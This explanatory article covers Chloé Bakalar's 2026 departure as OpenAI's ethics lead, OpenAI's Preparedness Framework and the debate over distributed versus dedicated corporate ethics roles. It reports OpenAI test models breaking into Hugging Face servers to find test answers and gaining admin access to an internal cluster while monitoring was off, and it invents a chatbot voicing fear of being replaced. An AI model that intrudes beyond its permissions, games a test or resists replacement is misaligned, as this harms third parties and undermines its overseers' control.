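# Chloé Bakalar's departure from OpenAI and the other safety leaders who left in 2026

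## How OpenAI organised safety and ethics before the summer of 2026

In August 2025, the ethicist Chloé Bakalar became AI ethics lead at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. She left in July 2026 without an announcement. Her departure became public on 10 August, when the Financial Times published *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

Several senior people left OpenAI within weeks of Bakalar, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Heidecke worked on safety and Bakalar on ethics, which OpenAI handled differently. The company had a written procedure for the most serious safety risks, but a spokesperson told the Financial Times that no single person or team was responsible for ethics.

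### Safety, alignment and ethics

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing harm, through misuse, accident or their own behaviour. One safety question is whether a chatbot could help a person with only basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. Researchers can partly answer this by experiment, giving the model the relevant tasks and asking biologists to judge the results.

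Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) asked about the hardest version of the problem, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" Alignment does not cover all of safety, because a model that did exactly what its user wanted would still be dangerous if that user wanted a weapon.

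AI ethics is work on what an AI system ought to do and how it should treat people. Reasonable people disagree on some of its questions, such as whether a chatbot should let a lonely user come to treat it as a friend. Evidence on whether such users end up lonelier helps, but people who accept the same evidence may still weigh comfort against dependence differently. Technology companies hire ethicists to lead work on how their products affect users and society, and according to the Financial Times the job can also involve product development and regulation.

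### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out the company's rules for the most serious safety risks. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was still in force in mid-2026. In a post of 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to those risks and published a companion document on its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI changed its safety rules again after the summer.

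The framework deliberately covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five conditions. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm, and that harm must be severe, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of capability met these conditions in version 2, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each.

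| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone |
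| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a capable mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The model fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a Critical capability creates a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI may keep developing a High model under suitable security controls, but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so the instruction in all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness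 Framework*, an outside critique, pointed out this gap.

OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported when version 2 appeared. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said played no part in the actual work. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

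Version 2 also removed persuasion from the framework, because OpenAI judged that it did not meet the criteria for severe harm. OpenAI would address political manipulation through its usage policies and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and would keep studying how its products affect users' emotional well-being. Both subjects raise questions close to those an ethicist studies. Harm to a lonely user falls far below the threshold of thousands of deaths, so the framework's procedure for holding back a model did not apply.

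### From a test result to a decision

The procedure starts with automated tests. Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs it through a set of evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since better techniques may later draw out more.

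The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, which safeguards block each route, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones.

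All of this is advice. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group's participation, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

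On paper, the chief executive and the board could stop a release. Everyone below them could only slow one down by asking for more evidence or advising against it. The Preparedness team, whose fate was disputed in 2026, assessed the models. The Safety Advisory Group oversaw the framework together with the "safety organization leader", who by mid-2026 was presumably Heidecke. The procedure included no role for an ethicist.

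The framework's wording had already caused one public argument. In February 2026 safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cybersecurity. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, where a model works against its developers' intentions, before large-scale use of such a model inside the company. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which the model had not shown (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI's reading does not fit well with the layout of its own document, where the phrase about autonomy appears in the description of the risk and the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition.

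### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

By the time version 2 appeared, OpenAI had already closed two teams that worked on longer-range problems. On 5 July 2023 it had announced one of them, the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team worked on aligning systems much smarter than people. Existing methods depend on humans being able to supervise a model's work, and OpenAI expected those methods to fail once humans could no longer do so. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then apply vast amounts of computing power to its work. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

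The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. Four days later, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received close to 20%. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The team instead drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Without an agreed measure, the team would have struggled to show in any one quarter that the company had broken its promise.

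The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024. It had advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI of about human-level ability. Its head, Miles Brundage, left after more than six years to continue his work with fewer constraints, Fortune (2024) reported. According to Quartz, Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. The team's economic researchers moved under the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined other teams. A small Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had formed in September 2024, no longer existed by February 2026.

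### The listing and the Hugging Face incident

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. OpenAI gave no date for the stock market listing and said that "it may be a while" (*Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, 2026).

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to the test. The test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI had deliberately left off some of the protections used in its public products. One of the models was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Another, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, accounted for most of the activity.

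OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It dates the intrusion to 10 and 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the incident to its own models. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators found the link on 20 July, and the company disclosed it publicly the next day. The models had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. They had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Bakalar also left in July, but the Financial Times does not give the day, so she may have left before or after the admission.

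An OpenAI team had seen a model reach the internet against the rules in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the wider problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring it used on much of its other work was not running on this test. The current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July.

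Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the unreleased model appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but saw room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the ones in this case qualify. Even if they do not, a model can also reach Critical by devising and executing a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. It is also unclear what counts as new or well defended.

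OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point. On 28 July it promised to take its finished review to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In the August account, OpenAI wrote that its forthcoming Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities" and that its largest planned training run of one kind remained on hold. Neither statement is a finding that the model behind the break-in was Critical.

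In September the chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and said that, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and OpenAI had cut its target for private fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

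## Chloé Bakalar's work at OpenAI and what is known of her exit

The Preparedness Framework gave an ethicist no part in deciding whether to release a model, so any influence Bakalar had at OpenAI must have come some other way. In her earlier job at Meta, she joined the engineers' team and tried to influence their decisions as they made them, which suggests how she preferred to work.

### From political theory to Meta

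Bakalar trained as a political theorist. She earned her first degree at New York University and a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, where her dissertation examined speech in democratic life, according to *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026). In April 2026 she told an audience at Swarthmore College that she had started out wondering how people's means of communication "make us better or worse people". The question led her to AI because so much of that communication happens through technology, according to *‘AI and the Future of Humanity’* (2026) in the college's student newspaper, The Swarthmore Phoenix.

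Bakalar held a postdoctoral post in values and public policy at Princeton University, with appointments at three research centres. One was the Center for Information Technology Policy. Its profile of her, *Chloé Bakalar*, credits her with co-founding the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, where academics from several fields met technology companies to discuss how the companies' products were affecting society. She became an assistant professor of political science at Temple University, in Philadelphia, in 2018. The Financial Times also lists a post at University College London, without a date.

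Soon after she arrived at Temple, Facebook (now Meta) approached her about a new job as an AI ethicist. Bakalar was very sceptical at first because of her ethical views, but she took the job for "a chance to fix" the problems she saw, and to do so at Facebook's scale. She joined its Responsible AI team in May 2019, according to a speaker biography from Health Evolution, and kept her Temple post alongside it. The Swarthmore Phoenix reports that she left Temple in 2024.

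*硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), an essay for the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, links the job to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The consultancy had bought data that an app collected without permission from about 87 million Facebook users, and a whistleblower exposed this in 2018. According to the essay, Facebook wanted ethicists with both academic standing and practical ability to help it out of the crisis. The timing fits, but The Swarthmore Phoenix's report of Bakalar's own account mentions no particular scandal.

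Bakalar said that as a member of the technical team, she had the same interests and incentives as the people "really making the decisions". She did not want to treat AI ethics as a research subject or a matter of compliance, as companies often have. In her programme at Meta, she identified the ethical questions that the company's AI products raised, explained them to colleagues, and designed tools to help product staff take them into account. Neither biography gives an example of a tool. 波波夫 describes engineering checks that covered a product from beginning to end, and the Financial Times reported that Bakalar worked the programme's principles into Instagram and Facebook. Bakalar or Meta presumably supplied the biographies, so they are better evidence of what the programme was for than of how well it worked.

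### When she became chief ethicist

According to The Swarthmore Phoenix, Bakalar was chief ethicist at Meta from 2019 to 2025, but Ramesh dates the title from November 2021 to August 2025. In *OpenAI verliert seine einzige Ethikerin*, a German-language blog post that separates documented facts from speculation, Januschewsky (2026) also puts the start in late 2021 and objects to the phrase "six years as chief ethicist".

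The later date for her becoming chief ethicist is more likely. The Swarthmore Phoenix article says that Meta first approached her about an "AI Ethicist" position, without "chief" in the title, and 波波夫 also describes her first role there as an embedded one in applied ethics. It is easy to assume she was chief ethicist from the start, because both biographies give her that title and then say she joined in 2019. Ramesh appears to credit the exact months to the Financial Times, but its report does not contain them. They may come from Bakalar's LinkedIn profile, which Januschewsky had seen. If they are right, Bakalar spent a little over six years at Meta, about three years and nine months of them as chief ethicist.

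### Ethics in model development

One unnamed person familiar with Bakalar's role told the Financial Times that she worked on ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. Bakalar has discussed each of these subjects in public. Two of those discussions date from her time at OpenAI. IE Insights' *Who Decides AI's Values?* (2026) is an interview that a Spanish university published on 4 March 2026, and the Swarthmore discussion took place on 11 April. Both accounts show how she thought about the work, but neither names an OpenAI model or policy that she shaped or establishes how much of her work reached the products.

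A company that trains a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot should do when good aims conflict. An honest answer may hurt a distressed user, and respecting a user's choice may put that user at risk. The company settles these cases through the rules it writes, the answers it rewards in training and the behaviour it tests for. Bakalar called her job "very applied, practical ethics", by which she meant asking both what ought to happen and what was feasible. She saw little value in ethics as "grand statements", such as a company's list of principles declaring that it cares about fairness and safety. A commitment to fairness does not tell an engineer which of two answers to reward. She preferred to talk about "ethics-forward decision making".

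She also opposed building a single ethical theory into a model. She wanted a model to learn many values, and to learn that people can reasonably weigh them differently. She said part of her role was to help colleagues see that theirs was not the only view of what is good, but also that "some things might actually be just bad".

Someone still has to choose the values and decide what is simply bad. Bakalar told IE Insights that this should not be up to one person with a multi-billion-dollar company, especially when the technology affects billions of people. She wanted to involve civil society groups, academics, regulators, users and the people who build the systems. Her methods included ordinary polling and deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public studies and discusses a question before answering it. She expected a sense of direction rather than exact consensus, and the company would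 revise that direction as opinions and technology changed.

At Swarthmore she was more doubtful about asking only users, whose answers may be shallow or may not reflect their actual preferences. A deliberative poll partly addresses the shallowness by giving participants time and information, but it does less to ensure that they express their actual preferences. Neither account of her views covers the hardest case, in which the public and the company want different things.

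Bakalar did not think that intelligence and morality were closely correlated, so she rejected the idea of a "supermorality", in which a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right answers by itself. In her view, developers have to work on a model's moral judgement separately from its capabilities.

### How people interact with AI

Bakalar told the Swarthmore audience that she worried less about AI causing the "destruction of all humans" than about the "deterioration of parts of what we consider humanity". She compared AI with satellite navigation, which made it easier to find the way, but people lost their older navigation skills and some of their connection with their surroundings. She thought the exchange could be worth making as long as people made it deliberately. She suggested that before using AI for a task, people should ask why they are doing the task at all, and then why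 they are using AI to do it.

Her main example was education. Students who hand an assignment to a chatbot lose the practice it was meant to provide, and unlike most adults, they are still developing the skills in question. Jonny Thakkar, the political scientist who hosted the discussion, raised the more hopeful possibility that people would come to value difficult skills more once they no longer needed them, and would practise them for the satisfaction of doing something themselves. Both could happen, with some people keeping up a skill for pleasure while most let it go.

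Thakkar also raised sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to flatter their users. Bakalar replied that people tend to push back against overt flattery once they realise it is fake. This is reassuring only about flattery that users notice. Her doubts about expressed preferences are relevant to subtler flattery, because a company may end up rewarding it by tuning a chatbot to the answers people say they like.

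She did not think companies usually set out to design harmful features. She said the amount of randomness behind a given feature "may be more terrifying" than malice. If she was right, many harms to users begin as accidents, and a company will find them early only if someone is looking for them.

### Machine consciousness and moral agency

The debate over machine consciousness is about whether an AI system could have experiences. If a system could suffer, people might owe it some consideration. A separate question is whether a system could be a moral agent, meaning something responsible for its actions. A baby, for example, has experiences, but nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

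Bakalar had addressed the first question in December 2023, while still at Meta, on a panel about trust at the Forbes Healthcare Summit. She said that language models were "still prediction machines", not feeling entities, and said of sentience, "We are so far away from that." Pearl (2026) recalled the remarks in *OpenAI’s Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn’t Replaced*, for Gizmodo. On the same panel, she called the ability to make people feel heard and understood "immensely important", especially in health care. A chatbot may give patients that feeling without having feelings itself, so a company has to decide how its chatbot should talk about its inner life even if the company is sure it has none.

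By April 2026 she was addressing the second question, warning against "granting moral agency" to AI because doing so could play down the responsibility of the people who make and use it. That position is compatible with almost any view of consciousness. She had made her firm statement on sentience twenty months before she joined OpenAI, and models had changed a great deal by the time she left. Neither remark shows what she advised the company on the subject.

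### The Financial Times report

Almost all public information about Bakalar's exit comes from the Financial Times report of 10 August, and some of its claims are better supported than others.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| She joined in August 2025 as AI ethics lead | The Financial Times; The Swarthmore Phoenix gave her the same title in April 2026 |
| She left in July 2026, with no public announcement | The Financial Times, which gives no day |
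| She no longer works at OpenAI | The Financial Times; OpenAI responded by thanking her for her contributions |
| She worked mainly on the three areas described above | One anonymous person familiar with her role |
| She was the only dedicated ethicist, and there is no replacement | The same anonymous person; OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Why she left | Nobody; Bakalar declined to comment and OpenAI gave no reason |

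According to Pearl, OpenAI sent the Financial Times a statement only after the newspaper first published its report. An early Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型安全引发担忧 AI伦理负责人离职* (2026), published on the morning of 11 August Beijing time, noted that the company had not yet answered a request for comment. In the statement, a spokesperson thanked Bakalar, said that ethics had no single owner at the company, and added that OpenAI had recently introduced several systems to prevent its models from misbehaving. Those systems concern safety, and the spokesperson's mention of them does not explain who would take over Bakalar's work.

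Pearl asked OpenAI to confirm that it no longer had an ethicist and received the same statement again. The statement is consistent with the anonymous source's account, since a company can spread ethical questions across many teams and still employ only one person to work on them full time. OpenAI could easily have corrected the claim if it had another dedicated ethicist. Its silence on this point is weak evidence for the claim, because companies often decline to discuss staffing.

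The Financial Times also quoted Bakalar from "a recent AI conference", which it did not name or date. "We're constantly building the plane while flying it," she told the audience, adding that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no one person should be "the moral centre of an AI developer". These words are not in the IE Insights transcript or The Swarthmore Phoenix's report, so they probably come from a different event. Bakalar described herself at the conference as "someone whose job it is to lead this work", which suggests she was still in the post. The quotation was therefore probably not a parting comment, although it appears at the end of an article about her departure.

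### How later coverage changed the story

The first details to change in later reports were her title and how she left. The Financial Times called her "head of ethics" in its headline and AI ethics lead in the text. Most later reports used "head of ethics", which suggests a department, whereas the anonymous source described a single specialist. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed her exit under departures from the safety and alignment teams, and Ramesh placed her in the "research and safety divisions". The Financial Times did not say which team she belonged to or whom she reported to.

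It also wrote only that she "left", which could mean that she resigned, that her contract ended or that her post was removed. The Free Press Journal (2026), an Indian newspaper, used "resigned" in its headline but "has left" in its text. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* follows the same pattern, and neither article gives a source for the claim that she resigned. "Just quit" also makes it sound as if she left in August, when the news appeared.

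波波夫 instead dates her exit to the end of July, citing the Financial Times, which had written only "last month". A summary on the website that published the essay gives the year as 2025. If she left at the end of July 2026, her exit would have come after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, which makes it easier to suppose that she left because of the incident.

Some reports also made stronger claims about the vacancy than others. The anonymous source said there was no replacement. In Ramesh's version, the same person said OpenAI had "no plans to replace her directly", which implies the company had made a decision about the post. 波波夫 wrote that OpenAI had declared it would no longer have a single chief ethics officer, but the spokesperson had only described how the company handled ethics and had announced nothing about the post. On 25 August, Januschewsky still described the position as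 unfilled.

The largest addition was the motive given in the summary at the head of 波波夫's essay, which asserts that Bakalar lacked organisational support and a real say at OpenAI, left under commercial pressure, and went back to academia. The summary gives a similar explanation for her departure from Meta, which had broken up its Responsible AI team in 2023. But Bakalar stayed at Meta until August 2025, more than a year and a half later, so the break-up can hardly have been the whole reason. The Financial Times reported neither pressure on her at OpenAI nor a next job. Ramesh mentions that she sits on the advisory council of the Princeton technology policy centre, but describes this as a position she already held. Her LinkedIn profile still listed the OpenAI role when the news broke, according to Januschewsky and The Free Press Journal, so it did not show where she had gone.

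Other reports suggested a protest more indirectly. The Financial Times wrote that her exit followed departures by safety researchers "amid growing scrutiny", but did not claim that the scrutiny played any part in her leaving. The Free Press Journal wrote that "unlike Bakalar's exit", the departure of Johannes Heidecke stemmed from a reorganisation "rather than any stated disagreement over safety". This could suggest that Bakalar had stated such a disagreement, which the newspaper did not report. Tom's Guide was more careful in its article than in its headline, warning that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence. Januschewsky wrote that anyone who presented the exit as a protest was making it up.

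Bakalar's public remarks could be read as a protest, but they do not establish why she left. At Swarthmore, three months before her departure, she said that "we do better when we go a little bit more slowly", because that leaves more time to check for dangers and to ask what the technology is for. She doubted that companies would slow down, since each believes that a rival would then go faster and do worse. She also saw little sign that Congress would pass regulation or that fines would restrain large firms.

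In the IE Insights interview a month earlier, however, she had called opportunity cost the biggest risk. She feared that people preoccupied with the end of humanity would try "to pull back AI as much as possible", as had happened with investment in nuclear energy, and that others would miss out on AI's benefits. This is compatible with wanting AI developed more slowly, and she expressed both views publicly while OpenAI employed her.

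## One ethicist or many owners: the argument over how to organise ethics

OpenAI responded to the news of Bakalar's departure by saying that ethics had no single owner. This describes a form of distributed ethics, in which many teams are responsible for ethical questions. The company's spokesperson told the Financial Times that ethical considerations were "deeply embedded" in how its research teams build models.

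*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) explains that in corporate language, owning a project means being responsible for it, often across several divisions. A company without an owner for ethics may have many employees who think about it but nobody who is accountable if they all forget.

Bakalar had also argued in her conference remarks that responsibility for ethics should be shared, saying, "You shouldn't just come to people like me." Januschewsky observed that OpenAI made the same argument when it responded to the news of her departure.

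Bakalar and OpenAI both wanted the people who build a model to think about ethics themselves. But Bakalar also said that her job was to lead the work, so she had in mind a company where everyone shares the responsibility and someone leads. OpenAI mentioned no leader. Her remarks support spreading the work, but not leaving her post empty.

Neither of them addressed whether anyone at OpenAI has the job of raising an ethical objection, recording it and taking it to someone who can act on it. Januschewsky argued that distributed responsibility is only as good as its documentation, and that what matters is who holds a veto and what happens when that person uses it. OpenAI had not publicly answered either question by 25 August. OpenAI's chief executive and board can stop a release, so Januschewsky went too far in concluding that nobody can if ethics has no named owner. The difficulty is getting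 an employee's ethical concern to the chief executive or board.

### The case for many owners

The best argument for distributed ethics is timing, because engineers who consider ethics as they work do not have to wait for a consultation. A chatbot's behaviour depends on many small decisions about its training data and which answers to reward, and these become harder to reverse as a launch approaches. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Several described good experiences when a product team consulted them at the design stage, while their suggestions could still change the product's direction. More often the team came to them after it had trained the model, and any correction had to be rushed before the deadline.

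They also know how the model works. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that staff with backgrounds in ethics, law or design often struggled to turn a principle into something an engineer could carry out. An ethicist may correctly say that a chatbot should not encourage dependence, but someone still has to find which part of the training causes it.

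A specialist can also give other employees an excuse to avoid ethics work. Ali and colleagues found that some product teams treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. A lone ethicist at a large developer can attend only a fraction of the meetings where people make relevant decisions, and the work may stop if that person leaves. Sharing responsibility among many owners makes a company less dependent on one employee's judgement and willingness to stay.

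### The case for a dedicated post

People who share ethics work alongside other jobs may not have time for it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven did responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Some volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. One practitioner described raising a concern about unfair algorithms and running into the question "Whose job is this?" Uncertainty about roles was a common reason for work not getting done.

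The same study also has evidence for distributed ethics. A few organisations had begun to review their AI systems before problems became public, and often divided the work and accountability among several teams. In some, legal teams provided oversight. These organisations gave people defined tasks, which is different from telling everyone to care about ethics. OpenAI's short statement does not make clear which of these the company does.

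A second advantage of a dedicated post is independence. Engineers and product managers usually have launch dates and targets to meet, and an ethical objection can threaten both. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director they call Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and that ethical problems rarely came up at a well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. One director proves little about other companies, but his answer shows how a team can sincerely apply its own standards and still miss a problem outsiders can see.

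It is difficult for an ethicist to influence a product early and stay independent. An ethicist who shares the engineers' incentives, as Bakalar did at Meta, could have the same reasons to want a launch to go ahead. Tom's Guide described a similar trade-off for safety teams. A company could have the ethicist work beside the engineers but report to someone outside the product team, so that delaying a launch would not harm the ethicist's career.

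A dedicated post gives colleagues and outsiders a named person to ask. Deng and colleagues recommend explicit responsibility for results, with defined roles, dedicated staff and a known path for escalating concerns. They also recommend making ethics part of ordinary product reviews and launch decisions. A company that followed their advice would have both the many owners OpenAI described and someone in a post like Bakalar's.

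### What company ethicists can achieve

The post gives its holder little power. The staff Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found their coworkers friendly but lacked support from senior managers. They could rarely order a change to a product, so they relied on persuasion and personal contacts. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for each change.

Product launches were the biggest obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money that an ethics review needed, and often resisted anything that would delay them. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

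Companies also rewarded what they could count, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that slowing the spread of harmful material would cost less than letting it continue, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed score.

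Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. The same intern had three managers in three months. A company that relies on informal contacts between its ethicist and its engineers may have to rebuild much of its ethics work after every restructuring.

Some ethics staff adapted how they talked. One, whom the researchers call Kate, rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works as long as the ethical choice also improves the product, but it is less useful when the right answer is to leave a feature out. Several people in the study recalled cases where the best solution was not to use AI at all.

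Objecting could also be risky. Another participant, called Dave, had started the ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem near a launch, and saw no protection for himself if he had to become a whistleblower. Participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

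Metcalf and colleagues had described the underlying conflict four years earlier, after talking to people who led ethics work in the technology industry. They found that companies risked absorbing ethics into three older commitments: meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. Meritocracy here means trusting talented people to work out the right answer. Technological solutionism tries to fix social problems with better technology, and market fundamentalism leaves little room for ethics that costs money. Trusting talent is a poor reason to adopt distributed ethics, because it makes training and outside criticism seem unnecessary.

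Later research suggests that the work has become more professional but remains insecure. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), researchers interviewed AI ethics professionals across eight technology companies. Because the teams were "organizationally precarious" and turnover was high, they included people who had left such jobs within the previous three years.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that dedicated roles and routine checks had become more common since 2023. In one of these studies, Vaast (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many teams were short of staff, and jobs in design, policy and work with users were often insecure.

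Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Interviews were the most common method in the review, used in 106 studies, while only two studies ran controlled experiments. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The research therefore explains what frustrates ethics staff better than it shows which arrangement produces better products. Most of it also concerns older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for separate research at OpenAI and other leading AI developers, where the speed and the stakes may create different problems.

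### A hypothetical example: a model says it is conscious

In an invented case, a company releases a chatbot. After a few weeks, the chatbot starts telling some users, in long conversations, that it is conscious and afraid of being replaced. Some users are distressed, and others spend hours each day keeping it company.

When a user asks whether the model is conscious, the company could train it to deny it, to call the question unresolved, or to change the subject. A flat denial may express more certainty than anyone has. Calling the question unresolved is more cautious, but a lonely user may hear it as a yes. Bakalar warned that if people begin to see the model as a moral agent, they may also blame it for harm that the company caused. A policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not cover how the model should answer.

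Suppose first that the company has many owners for ethics and no ethicist. Customer support would probably notice the problem first, through complaints, but Deng and colleagues found that companies rarely design their support channels to detect this kind of harm. If the complaints do reach the team that trained the model, an engineer may discover that the training rewarded warm, personal answers and that the claims of consciousness were a side effect. The engineer could start correcting it the same day. Distributed ethics works best in cases like this, where the person who sees the harm also understands its cause.

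Shared ownership works less well if the teams disagree. A researcher may object that training the model to deny consciousness would teach it to assert something nobody knows. The communications team may want a clear denial, while the product team points out that users like the current version. Each team is responsible for part of the question, but none has to take the disagreement to an executive. The team with the nearest deadline may settle it by releasing whatever version is ready. An engineer who still objects can go to a senior manager, but has to decide alone whether that is worth the personal risk. The company may keep no record of the objection.

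Now suppose the company has one ethicist. The ethicist may hear about the complaints later than the engineers, but could have raised the question before the release, when a test for such claims would have been easy to add. Once the problem appears, they have time to consult outside experts, compare possible answers and write a recommendation that includes the objections to it. An executive can reject the recommendation, but then there is a record of who decided and why.

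However, the ethicist cannot retrain the model and may misunderstand what caused its behaviour. If the ethicist has no direct access to executives, the recommendation may only reach a product manager who doesn't want to delay a launch. And if the ethicist has just left without a replacement, the engineers may not know whom to tell.

A company could avoid the worst failures of both arrangements by letting engineers investigate and correct the model while making a named person responsible for recording any disagreement and taking it to an executive by a fixed date. That person need not be a philosopher. A philosopher would be more useful for working out what the model ought to say than for making sure that someone decides. Participants in the workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews went further and recommended that people at several levels of an organisation be able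 to veto a decision.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

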